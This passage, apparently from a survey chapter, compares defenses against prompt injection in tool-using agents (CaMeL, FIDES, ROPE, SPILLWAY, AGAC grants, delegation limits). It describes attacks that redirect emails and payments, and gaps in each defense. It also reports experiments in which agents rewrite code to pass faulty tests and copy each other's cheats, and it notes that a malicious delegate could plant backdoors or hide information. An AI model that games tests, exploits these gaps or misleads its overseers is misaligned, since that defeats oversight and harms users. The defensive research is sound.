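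FIDES checks the labels just before the last call. Costa and colleagues suggest a policy for a messaging tool that requires the call and the recipient to be trusted but allows the message to be untrusted. This policy expresses the split as a rule about labels. A hostile page could still make the summary empty. As in Willison's design, a policy may let the planner see an answer chosen from a fixed list, such as one of three managers.

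The policy has to cover the recipient, though. Costa and colleagues use a simpler rule for most of their examples, which accepts any call the planner generated from trusted inputs, whatever its arguments contain. In one example, the user asks the agent to create a calendar event if an email requests a meeting. The quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants from the email, and these go straight into the calendar call. Whoever wrote the email therefore decides whom the agent invites, even though the participants are part of the route.

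On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with the checks. The labeling favored FIDES, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field in which the benchmark plants an attack. Developers deploying a real agent have to decide which fields to distrust without knowing where attacks will appear.

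Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. The feature is experimental, and developers have to turn it on. The post describes settings that apply to a whole tool. If a developer sets the email tool to refuse untrusted input, the framework blocks the summary to John Doe or asks a person to approve it. If the tool accepts untrusted input, the setting doesn't distinguish the recipient from the body. This is the single decision per call that PACT's designers argued against. By default, the framework also hides untrusted results from the main model, which would then normally take the address from the user's request. But it treats a tool's output as trusted unless the developer labels it otherwise, so text from an unlabeled web reader would bypass the protection.

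### ROPE and rules for each task

CaMeL and FIDES both rely on the model that plans the tool calls. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), which builds on them, explicitly assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. A check just before each call can work with weaker assumptions about the agent because it depends on the proposed action, not on how the agent arrived at it.

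ROPE takes this approach. The agent reads whatever it likes and plans as it goes. Before it starts, a separate model called the router reads the user's request and some trusted account information, and chooses a rule for each sensitive argument. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, define several rules, including these:

- The value must appear in the user's request.
- It may also come from a source the user named, if the platform can authenticate that source.
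- It may also come from the user's own records, such as past orders.
- It must be one of a fixed set of values that the router chose.
- Any value is acceptable.

Ordinary software then enforces the rules. It allows a call to tool f only if

xₚ ∈ Admₜ(π(f, p)) for every sensitive argument p

where xₚ is the proposed value, π(f, p) is the rule for that argument, and Admₜ is the set of values the rule accepts at step t. The rules stay fixed during the task, but the set can grow as the agent reads more from accepted sources. In the email task, the router can fix the recipient as John Doe's address and leave the body free. A stranger's address then fails the check however cleverly the page persuaded the agent to use it. ROPE also requires a value to match as a whole, which closes the gap in INTENTFLOW's matching rule.

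Authentication lets ROPE accept some outside values that a stricter rule would block. If the user asks the agent to follow Alice's email, ROPE can accept an account number from a message that the mail system verifies as Alice's, but not from an attacker's message signed with her name. A web page or file has no verified author, so ROPE treats all of its text as something an attacker could have written. In one test, the user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill using the instructions in the bill. The account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE blocked the payment.

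The standard attack succeeded against ROPE 51 times across both benchmarks and all the agents that Ma and colleagues tested. In 23 cases, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a permitted destination, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. The other seven worked because the user had left a sensitive argument entirely to untrusted content. So 44 of the 51 worked by influencing what the agent said, which ROPE does not try to control.

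### SPILLWAY's check on targets

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) uses no router and relies on how tools return data. Tools return an email's sender, a payment's recipient and a channel's members in dedicated fields, while injected instructions usually arrive as free text in a message body or web page. SPILLWAY indexes the identities in those fields before the agent sees the results as text. Only tools that read data can add to the index, and a read adds nothing if its arguments came from tool output.

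When the agent proposes a call, SPILLWAY looks for targets that the agent could have picked up from a tool. Let T be the user's task, U the text of all tool output so far, and X the targets of the call. The novel targets are

{x ∈ X : some identifier t in x has t ∈ U and t ∉ T}

An identifier here is an email address, a web address or the complete value. SPILLWAY then applies these steps in order:

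1. It blocks the call if it would give a new person access to a workspace or channel and the user did not name that person.
2. It blocks a deletion that the user did not ask for.
3. It blocks targets that fail basic checks, such as an address that matches only part of a known value.
4. It allows the call if every novel target is in the index and none also appears in free text. A call with no novel targets passes here.
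5. It allows the call if a fixed delegation rule covers every novel target, for example because the user told the agent where to find the address.
6. It sends some of the remaining calls to a judge, and allows those that the judge approves.
7. It blocks everything else.

The judge is a language model that decides separately whether the task implies this recipient and whether the user requested this action and content. A call passes only if both answers are yes, and a missing answer counts as no. The judge sees only calls that the fixed rules have refused, so a bad judge can let extra calls through but cannot weaken the rules themselves.

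A sanitizer limits what the judge can let through. Before the agent reads a tool's output, fixed rules remove text that addresses the agent, imitates a chat message or claims that a payee's account has changed. SPILLWAY keeps the removed text and never passes the judge a target that appears in it. When Lim and colleagues ran the test without the sanitizer, the judge approved a transfer to the attacker's account because the user had asked the agent to "pay the bill".

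In the email task, John Doe's address is in the request, so the call passes. A stranger's address planted in the page is novel and missing from the index, so SPILLWAY rejects it unless a delegation rule or the judge allows it. These exceptions also help when the user asks the agent to write to the contact address on the page, which SPILLWAY may accept but ROPE rejects.

In the weaker form of the split, the trusted input alone determines the allowed set. SPILLWAY's index departs from this because it includes anyone whose address reaches a dedicated field, so an attacker can enter it by sending the user an email. Lim and colleagues tested 126 cases in which the malicious emails came from the attacker's own address. The attack worked against the undefended agent in only one case, and the target check blocked it because the injected text also repeated the address. An instruction to reply to the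 sender would not need to repeat the address, so the check might not block it.

### SPILLWAY's results

Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY with three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-Coder 30B and Qwen3 8B, on AgentDojo's four task suites, with 2,847 attacked pairs in total. Under the benchmark's standard attack, the agent never sent an action to a target chosen by the attacker, compared with an average of 30.5% of the time without a defense. If the pairs were independent, the true rate would be below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. SPILLWAY also raised the average share of tasks completed under attack from 41.7% to 47.4%, because an agent that never reads the injection is less likely to abandon the user's task for it.

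The sanitizer had an advantage in this test because one of its rules removes the exact markers that the standard attack puts around its instructions. Stronger evidence comes from Qwen3 8B, where the target check stopped every attack even without the judge.

Attacks with other wording occasionally succeeded. PISmith, an attacker trained through reinforcement learning to write injections, succeeded in 56.8% of cases against undefended GPT-4o-mini and 0.6% against SPILLWAY, on average across the suites. However, the researchers replayed injections that PISmith had already written, so it could not learn from SPILLWAY's refusals. SPILLWAY also stopped all 389 injections from a set that AutoDojo had optimized against another defense, but SPILLWAY's designers had used four of these as examples when writing its rules. On a separate set of 144 banking cases, 1.4% of the attacks succeeded.

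These figures count only attacks that send an action to a target the user never named, and exclude those that change just the content of a message. SPILLWAY offers no guarantee against, for example, a phishing link in the email to John Doe. Someone also has to declare which of a new tool's arguments are targets and which of its fields hold identities. Lim and colleagues did not test frontier models or run CaMeL for comparison.

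### Granting effects instead of tools

ROPE and SPILLWAY check whether a call's arguments are acceptable. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) proposes checking what the call would do. In its model, AGAC, an effect consists of an action, a resource, any recipients and, where relevant, an amount. For example, sending a summary S to Alice has the effect disclose(S → Alice). Before the agent starts, a trusted service issues a grant containing a set C of permitted effects. The grant can also set conditions, such as a deadline or a manager's approval.

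Each call c has an effect contract κ(c), which lists everything the call could do. The list may be too long but must never leave out a real effect:

Effects(c) ⊆ κ(c)

The system allows a call only if κ(c) ⊆ C and the grant's other conditions hold. Everything the agent reads also has a role that depends on its source. A web page is data and may shape content. A company directory may count as evidence, which can settle a question the grant leaves open, such as the address of the user's manager. Only a source with the role of authority can change the grant, and text cannot change its own role.

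Wei and Xiong's central theorem is that data cannot widen authority: whatever the data contains, every effect the system permits belongs to C. The proof is short:

1. Data can reach the check only by influencing the arguments of the proposed call, because grants and contracts arrive separately with digital signatures that a web page cannot forge.
2. If the system permits a call c, then κ(c) ⊆ C.
3. Every effect of c belongs to κ(c), and therefore to C.

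This is the weaker form of the split, R(t, u) ∈ A(t), with C as the allowed set. The proof is simple because it assumes that contracts are accurate and that every effect passes through a check.

Suppose the grant permits only disclose(S → Alice), and a document contains an instruction to copy the summary to Bob as well. If the agent tries to email Bob, the contract for that call contains disclose(S → Bob), which is not in C, so the system refuses the call. If a less careful user had named both Alice and Bob in the grant, the same document could cause the agent to choose Bob. Wei and Xiong's rules reserve such choices for evidence, but their theorem does not rule out data influencing them. The document still gains no authority, because the user had already agreed that either person could receive the summary.

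A grant that leaves the agent no choice of arguments fixes which effects the system may permit, but not which ones occur. If it permits an email to Alice and an entry in the user's calendar, a document could lead the agent to do only one of them, do them in a different order, repeat one or give up. Each outcome stays within C, but the document can still influence whether the email goes out, so even the tightest grant doesn't meet the strict form of the split. Separate theorems cover delegation to other agents and shared budgets. Shared budgets can limit repetition, but the agent's remaining choices could still carry some information.

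An effect includes the data as well as the recipient, so AGAC can also cover cases that a check on recipients misses. In the earlier example, planted text put an application's credentials into a debugging report, and the email went to the right teammate. A grant to disclose the report would not permit disclosing the credentials, as long as the system's labels stayed attached to them in the report.

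Accurate contracts may be hard to get from outside services. If an email service cannot certify who will receive a particular message, its contract has to cover every possible recipient, and the system will refuse even the email to Alice. Wei and Xiong have not yet measured how AGAC performs in practice.

### How many tasks each defense loses

The table compares the share of tasks that agents completed without an attack. The FIDES figures are simple averages across AgentDojo's four suites. Only rows with the same benchmark and models are directly comparable.

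| Defense | Benchmark and agent | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% | 0% |
| ROPE | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% | 36.7% |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 84% | 50% |
| SPILLWAY | AgentDojo, three small models | 54.0% | 52.2% |
| ROPE, with the agent's own model as router | AgentDojo, three small models | 54.0% | 39.5% |

CaMeL's score of zero comes from Ma and colleagues' tests. AgentDyn's tasks often require the agent to change its plan after reading something, which is difficult when it has to plan before reading. In Fan and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL scored around 30%.

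Hiding data from the planner can even cause a new mistake when there is no attacker. In one AgentDyn task, the user asks the agent to send Alice Miller some SSH keys, which control access to code, and says her address is in the inbox. PFI, a defense that masks untrusted data, hid all the addresses from the planner, so the planner invented one and sent the keys there.

Some task failures under FIDES come from the model rather than the policy. GPT-4o often confused the names of variables, and replacing it with OpenAI's o1 raised completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Other failures are deliberate, such as when a banking task tells the agent to follow the instructions in an untrusted file.

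ROPE's results depend heavily on its router. The 36.7% in the table came from using Claude Opus 4.8 as the router. When Gemini 3 Flash was the router, it chose looser rules too often, and 5.8% of attacks succeeded. Forbidding the router to loosen the default rules stopped every attack, but with the cheaper routers the agent completed only 15% to 18.3% of tasks.

SPILLWAY loses the fewest tasks of the methods in the table and adds less than one model call per task. Lim and colleagues compared it with ROPE on seven suites, using the Opus router. Under attack, SPILLWAY completed 54.2% of tasks and ROPE completed 46.8%. SPILLWAY allowed no redirected actions, while ROPE allowed some on three suites. For the AgentDyn suites, though, Lim and colleagues had first declared the tools' roles and added rules for particular applications.

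Benchmarks may understate all of these drawbacks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, point out that most existing tests specify the task fully in the user's request. A defense can then do well by ignoring outside content, which would make it much less useful for tasks that depend on a configuration file or a condition the agent has to check. They tested eight defenses on tasks of this kind and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

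### What agent frameworks check by default

The common frameworks for building agents leave developers to enforce the split themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) examined the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All of them let a developer choose which tools the agent may use, but none checks by default whether the particular values in a call are authorized.

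LangChain, for example, looks up the tool that the model named, usually checks that the arguments have the right format, and runs the tool. The format check doesn't catch an attacker's account number, because it has the same format as a legitimate one. Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a call that changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's, and the framework carried it out on a simulated payment system. Stripe's toolkit can restrict the types of action and the permissions of the payment key, but its public code passes on the amount and customer that the model supplies. The study did not examine Stripe's remote servers or Microsoft's framework. Developers can add their own checks or require human approval.

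Mellafe Zuvic's own check, ScopeGate, compares each sensitive value with a list the operator wrote. It also caps payments and blocks any tool the operator has not listed. It denied the same payout call because the attacker's account was not on the list, and it blocked all 48 unauthorized calls in a set designed to get around it. An earlier version had accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that the comparison with the limit failed to catch.

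ScopeGate handles a harmful call the same way whether it comes from a prompt injection or a tampered model, but only if the list of permitted values never depends on the model's output, even indirectly. This is easy to ensure for a merchant with one payout account but much harder for an agent that has to find out whom to contact as it works.

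## Handing a task to another agent

ScopeGate can stop a harmful call from a tampered model, but most injection defenses, including CaMeL and FIDES, treat the planning model as trusted and only what it reads as untrusted. A planner already disposed to write to a stranger could put the stranger's address in the plan before the agent opened the page. Untrusted text would not have influenced that address, so a check on sources would normally allow it.

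The same risk arises whenever someone hands a task to an agent whose aims they can't vouch for. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Whoever does the work may want something different from whoever assigned it, and may withhold information as a result. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply the idea to AI in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper from February. Although an agent may still exploit loopholes in its objective, they think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda. They expect this to change once agents act for many different people and companies, because an agent that accepts a task may also be serving someone else.

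In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that a model may propose an action but something else has to authorize it. Training can make a model propose unauthorized actions less often, but it can't guarantee that it never will. Training also rewards a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted, and models sometimes satisfy the stand-in while defeating its purpose. Surapani and colleagues see this as a reason to put the check outside the trained model.

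### What still holds when the planner is untrusted

AGAC, the effect-based model from the previous section, grades attackers by what they control. The weakest controls only text that the agent reads. Stronger ones control tool descriptions, another agent in the chain, or a service that carries out calls. The strongest controls the agent's own model and can make it produce malicious plans. At every level, Wei and Xiong assume that the attacker does not control the service that issues grants, the people who sign effect contracts, or the code that checks calls. Their proof that data cannot widen authority does not assume that the planner is benign, so the limit on permitted effects holds even against the strongest attacker.

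As with ScopeGate's list, this works only if the planner doesn't help set the limit, and that condition is easy to break by accident. In one comparison between ROPE and SPILLWAY, the agent's own model was also the router that chose ROPE's rules. This setup is sensible against injection because the router never reads the page. It offers much less protection against a model with its own aims, since that model would choose the rules it then acts under.

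As with planted text, a grant can't guarantee the strict form of the split, because the planner still decides whether the email goes out and which permitted recipient gets it. The planner may also write the body, in which case the user's own agent is an untrusted source of content. Wei and Xiong's guarantees do not cover poor work or hidden signals that a compromised model could use to leak data.

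### Passing on part of a grant

An agent that enlists another agent has to give it some permissions. The basic rule is attenuation, which means passing on a grant only in equal or narrower form. In AGAC, a grant γ contains a set C of permitted effects, obligations O such as a manager's approval, constraints X on which sources may settle open questions, and validity conditions Δ such as a deadline. A second grant γ′ is no wider than γ, written γ′ ≤ γ, if

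C′ ⊆ C, O ⊆ O′, X ⊆ X′ and Δ′ ⇒ Δ

At each handover, a grant can therefore lose permissions and gain conditions, but not the reverse.

In Wei and Xiong's example, a user asks an assistant to summarize the quarter's expenses and send the summary to the user's manager, Alice. The assistant's grant lets it read the receipts and send the summary to Alice, lasts 24 hours, and allows one level of delegation. The assistant asks a second agent to review the summary and gives it a narrower grant that only permits reading the summary. The reviewer can't use this grant to send the summary to anyone, whether it tries on its own or because of a planted instruction.

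Wei and Xiong prove that delegation cannot amplify a grant. The theorem assumes that every handover follows the attenuation rule and that trusted code checks every call against the grant behind it. The system then never permits an effect outside the original grant, however many agents take part. The proof is by induction along the chain:

1. The original grant is no wider than itself.
2. Suppose some grant further along is no wider than the original. Its holder can pass on only a subset of its effects and must keep all of its conditions. A subset of a subset is still a subset, so the next grant is no wider than the original either.
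3. Repeating step 2 covers every grant in the chain. The check permits a call only if its effects belong to the grant behind it, so they also belong to the original.

This argument doesn't depend on the agents' motives, so it holds even when one of them is malicious. It does depend on each check having the full terms of the grant. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a system that takes a policy permitting one summary to be sent to Alice and turns it into a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service can validate that credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. Wei and Xiong point to cA2A, a system whose credentials carry the narrowed terms from agent to agent. Its technical report describes tests on 5,400 generated delegation chains, with verification taking about 0.22 milliseconds per step.

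A delegate may also have permissions of its own. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who authorizes an agent to summarize invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only, and the finance agent pays using its own valid credential. The finance agent is a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's example. Attenuation prevents the payment only if the system checks the payment against the user's grant, rather than against all of the finance agent's permissions.

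The theorem also permits an agent to hand over a complete copy of its grant, since a copy is no wider than the original. Tomašev and colleagues are stricter, and say a delegate should receive only the permissions its part of the task requires. They also propose meta-permissions, which limit what an agent may grant to others. An agent can be competent to use a permission but not to judge who else should have it, in which case an outside verifier may need to approve the transfer.

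### Depth, deadlines and revocation

Attenuation limits what delegates may do, but not how many there are or how long they keep their permissions. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) defines several kinds of delegation, including two that address these gaps. Depth-bounded delegation lets a permission travel at most K further steps, so K = 0 forbids the delegate from passing it on and K = 1 allows one more handover. Temporal delegation expires at a set time.

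A credential's deadline only roughly matches the end of the task. Surapani and colleagues note that a credential can remain valid after the agent has finished, or expire halfway through. They suggest also recording how often an agent has used a permission and whether the task is still active, because a call that was appropriate as the first step may not be appropriate as the fiftieth. Asking users to reauthorize more often can tire them, and tired users tend to grant broad permissions to make the questions stop.

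Revocation withdraws a permission before it expires. In AGAC, revoking a grant creates a new version of it, and the system refuses to start operations under the old one. Whether the system can stop an operation already in progress depends on how far it has got. With the bank's cooperation, the system may be able to cancel a payment that it has submitted but the bank has not completed. It can't recall an email that John Doe has received. Wei and Xiong therefore require fresh human approval for effects that nobody can reverse, such as disclosures and most payments.

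In a chain of agents, revocation has to reach every agent downstream. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers that cancel credentials along the whole chain if an agent's reputation drops suddenly or a monitor detects suspicious behavior. Ibrahim and Li get a similar effect by recomputing each permission when an agent tries to use it. If Bob's delegation to an agent expires, the next check finds no valid path from Bob to that agent and denies access. But the agent keeps any access Carol has separately granted it.

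### Two approaches to delegation

*Intelligent AI Delegation* goes well beyond permissions and treats delegation as a series of decisions about how to divide a task, whom to trust with each part, how closely to monitor the work and who is liable if it fails. For long delegation chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. The paper has no proof or experiment showing that the parts of this proposal work together.

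Ibrahim and Li's framework, published in June, addresses the narrower question of how software should decide what a delegate may access once someone has delegated a task. They store users, agents, documents and delegations as a graph. An agent may view a document only if a path of valid delegations leads from a human who may view the document to the agent, and the agent has an active session in the part of the organization the document belongs to. They prove that every permission an agent receives through their rules meets both conditions, and that adding agents does not change humans' permissions.

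The added checks were fairly fast. In the largest test, on a synthetic document store with about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds with the agent rules and 5.3 without them. The average roughly doubled because a few checks were much slower.

Tracing a permission to a human is a weaker guarantee than AGAC's. Ibrahim and Li confine each agent to a scope, but they let the policy's designer define when one delegation is narrower than another. Their examples also concern access to resources, such as viewing a folder or changing a repository. A permission to view a document doesn't determine who the agent may send it to. AGAC includes the recipient in the effect, so it more closely fits the split between where an action goes and what it says. However, Ibrahim and Li have a working implementation with measured overhead, and AGAC does not.

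### Limits that several agents share

Attenuation checks each grant separately against the original, so it may not enforce a limit on the total. Suppose a user lets an agent buy one item, and the agent asks two others to look for it, giving each permission to buy one. Neither delegate has a wider grant than the original agent, but together they can buy two items. A central record of purchases would not necessarily prevent this, because both delegates could check it before either has bought anything and see that one purchase remains.

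Atomic reservation closes this gap by combining the check and the claim into a single step that no other agent can interrupt. Before buying, a delegate asks a shared ledger to reserve the purchase. The ledger grants the first request and refuses the second. For a budget B, it maintains

reserved + committed ≤ B

The ledger accepts a reservation only if the total of reserved and committed amounts stays within B. A completed purchase moves an amount from "reserved" to "committed" without changing that total. Wei and Xiong use this to prove that spending under a grant never exceeds its budget, however many delegates there are and in whatever order they act. The proof assumes that the ledger stays available, or that purchases are blocked when it isn't, and that services report outcomes honestly.

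Retries complicate the accounting. If a shop does not respond, the agent may not know whether its purchase went through. AGAC counts the money as spent until the outcome is known, and gives each purchase an identifier that stays the same when the agent tries again, so that the shop can recognize a duplicate. Zhou and Zhang point out that a language model may instead change the order, split it or go to a different shop, and the new attempt then has a new identifier. The ledger would still block the second purchase if the limit were one item, but with a budget of $200, the agent could buy an $80 item twice.

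A budget limits only the task it belongs to, even when it is perfectly enforced. An agent that can get a fresh $200 grant for each task can divide one job into five tasks and spend $1,000. Wei and Xiong address this by also setting an overall limit for the principal and counting every task against it. If the user's overall limit is $200, the five tasks have to share it. The service that issues grants must then keep track of all the user's tasks, which makes it more complicated to run and makes every guarantee depend on it.

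### Influence that needs no permission

Delegates also affect each other through what they write. Surapani and colleagues distinguish a delegation graph, which records who gave authority to whom, from an information graph, which records where content came from and where it can go. Attenuation applies to the delegation graph, but a report from one agent to another travels through the information graph, and its recipient may have permissions the writer lacks.

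Extending Ibrahim and Li's example shows this. A developer, Alice, authorizes a planning agent, which lets one agent read a design document and can authorize another to change the code. The document contains an instruction to push the repository to production. The reading agent can't carry out the instruction because it has no access to the repository. But it could report that the design requires a push, and the planner could act on that report by authorizing the coding agent to push. Every check would pass, because Alice allowed the planner to delegate changes to the code.

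In the earlier notation, the first agent's report is c₁ = C₁(t, u), and the second agent's route is R₂(t, c₁). A check outside both agents can still ensure that

R₂(t, c₁) ∈ A(t)

for every possible report. Within A(t), however, the first agent may be able to steer the second without holding any of its permissions. A malicious delegate has several ways to exploit this. Tomašev and colleagues list returning subtly corrupted data, hiding a backdoor in otherwise good work, and planting instructions for the AI system that will check the result.

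### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how strongly agents influence each other through shared work. The study had 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session once per round. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. Agents were told not to write code to fit particular test inputs and to report a task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

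Each agent had its own copy of the problem and the same tools for reading and writing files, running the tests and submitting a solution. In the team experiments, each agent could also open a record of code its teammates had submitted, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted each submission. Agents did not give each other permissions, and reading the record did not expand what any of them could do.

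Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams whose members wrote the record themselves, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of that gap could reflect differences between the problems, since problems that are easier to cheat on would leave more cheats in the record. Vaid therefore also planted records and varied one feature at a time. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1.

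In another experiment, Vaid placed agents in 12 networks of 256 agents each and showed each agent the previous round's code from six neighbors. Vaid planted one cheater in each network and removed the labels, so agents could see the cheat but not whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so cheating did not spread to all later work.

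Agents seem to have treated the label partly as permission. They often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning, and they copied the same cheat less often when it was labeled rejected. But they also learned from the record how to pass a test that honest code could not, and most copied even rejected cheats. An effect-based grant would not have prevented either kind of influence, because honest and cheating agents submit code to the same place.

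Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time, while every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing one. The percentages may not carry over to other work, because all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a similar case outside experiments, in which unwanted behavior seems to have spread among agents through a message board. The foundation cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have encouraged behavior that had already begun.

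### Restricting and checking what agents pass on

One response is to limit the form of a message. A delegate might have to return a number, a date or one of three department names instead of free text, as in Willison's use of fixed categories. This leaves less room for planted instructions, but a short answer can still settle an important question. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a confidential draft has approval for release. That one-bit answer decides whether the draft leaves the organization, so the system also has to check that whoever answers has the right to approve the release.

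When agents need to exchange text, the system can keep that text separate from instructions. Zhou and Zhang describe multi-CaMeL, which sends trusted instructions and data from tools through separate channels, so the data never enters the receiving agent's instructions. Telling an agent to treat text only as information is a much weaker safeguard. In one of Vaid's experiments, a header marking the record as for information only reduced cheating with GPT-4.1 from 86% to 80%.

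The table compares this header with other changes Vaid tested. The last row combines two experiments in which agents moved on to a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat.

| Change | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| A header calls the record information only (GPT-4.1) | 86% | 80% |
| A line in the record reports that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| An honest agent posts a warning in the team chat; the cheat has no label | 64% | 21% |
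| A new agent takes over with only the first agent's notes | 70% | 39% |

The drop in the last row suggests that passing on less of the earlier conversation can help. Agents that had never seen a cheat still cheated on the new problem 32% of the time in both experiments, so using only notes removed most of the extra cheating. But the notes were free text, and Vaid did not test fixed-format messages.

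Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record labeled it as accepted. So if an overseer approves work quickly and corrects mistakes later, the first approval may already have influenced other agents.

Independent checks can prevent such approvals, but agents may still copy rejected work if they can see it. Vaid had a second copy of GPT-5.6 Luna review the submissions, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat copied it. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop agents from copying them.

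In longer chains, the original agent may be unable to inspect every agent's work. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent check the work of its own delegate and pass a signed report up the chain. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A checks B's work and B's signed assessment of C. The signature proves that B vouched for C's work, but A still has to trust B's ability to judge it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest having a third party certify B's checking process, and dividing tasks until each part has a result that someone can verify precisely. Software with good tests suits this approach. They expect delegating hard-to-verify work, such as open-ended research, to require either highly trusted agents or expensive oversight.

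## Deciding on the advice of a better-informed agent

An overseer who doesn't want to trust an agent with permissions can give it none and ask only for advice. The agent then investigates and produces only content, its recommendations, while a person makes every decision and keeps all the routing authority. The advice can still determine where the next action goes, as it did for the user who always accepted the agent's choice of manager. How much influence it has depends on how much the person knows without it.

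### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal can carry out one of several projects or none, and asks an agent to investigate them. The projects look identical at first, and at least one is bad enough that neither party would want to pick one without knowing more. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability e. Each can raise their own probability by putting in more effort.

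The principal's favorite project is worth B to her. The agent may prefer a different one, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests match. If the principal has formal authority, there are three cases:

- With probability E, the principal is informed and picks her own favorite, whatever the agent recommends.
- With probability (1 − E)e, only the agent is informed. It recommends its own favorite, and the principal accepts because she has no better option.
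- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither is informed and nothing happens.

In the second case, the agent has real authority. If E = 0.4 and e = 0.9, this happens 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the time. If the principal takes on more work, has less time for each decision, and E falls to 0.1, the agent's share rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, although the principal still has the right to make every decision. This calculation keeps e fixed, but in the model e also rises when E falls, because the agent gains more from investigating when the principal is less likely to overrule it.

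The principal has good reason to accept the agent's advice. Suppose B = 1 and α = 0.8, and leave out the cost of effort. With E = 0.1, a principal who ignored the agent would gain 0.1 on average, while one who accepted its recommendations would gain 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.8, or about 0.75. Being more skeptical would make her worse off unless she also had the time or skill to become better informed. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgent decisions among the things that shift real authority to subordinates, and someone who supervises several fast agents is likely to face both.

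In the model, the principal accepts every recommendation only because the agent's favorite project is never worse for her than doing nothing. If that project could be harmful, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent gives her information that rules it out. This works only if she can verify the information herself. For someone overseeing an AI agent, checkable evidence that a recommendation is not harmful may be more useful than a long argument that it is the best one.

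The agent may also have a reason to keep the principal uninformed. Suppose it knows something that would make her investigation easier. Let β be the average share of its maximum benefit that the agent gets when the principal chooses her favorite option. Aghion and Tirole show that the agent gains from sharing the information only if β > e. With e = 0.9, their interests would have to match almost perfectly. This result assumes that the agent pursues its own benefit. A model trained to be open may share the information anyway, but the principal relies more on that training as the model becomes more capable.

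### What a biased adviser can convey

Many decisions are about an amount rather than a choice between projects. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) studies how much a better-informed adviser with different aims can tell the decision-maker. Economists call such advice cheap talk, because the adviser gives up nothing by offering it and the listener can't check it.

Suppose a person has to set a budget, and the right amount is θ, a number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. An adviser knows θ, but the person doesn't. If the person chooses y, their loss is (y − θ)² and the adviser's is (y − θ − b)². The adviser therefore always wants a budget larger than θ by b, its bias. Both know b.

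The adviser can't credibly report θ exactly. If the person believed its reports, it would add b to every number. Sobel and Crawford prove that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behavior, the adviser in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains θ. The lengths of these intervals follow from three steps:

1. When the person learns the interval, the best choice is its midpoint.
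2. At the boundary aᵢ between two intervals, the adviser must be indifferent between the two midpoints, or it would misreport values close to the boundary. It would ideally like aᵢ + b there, so aᵢ + b must lie halfway between the midpoints.
3. Writing this out and rearranging gives aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b. Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it.

With b = 0.1, two intervals fit, with lengths 0.3 and 0.7. The adviser can credibly say "low" or "high", but nothing more precise. With b = 0.3, a second interval would have to be 1.2 longer than the first, which is impossible, so the advice conveys nothing.

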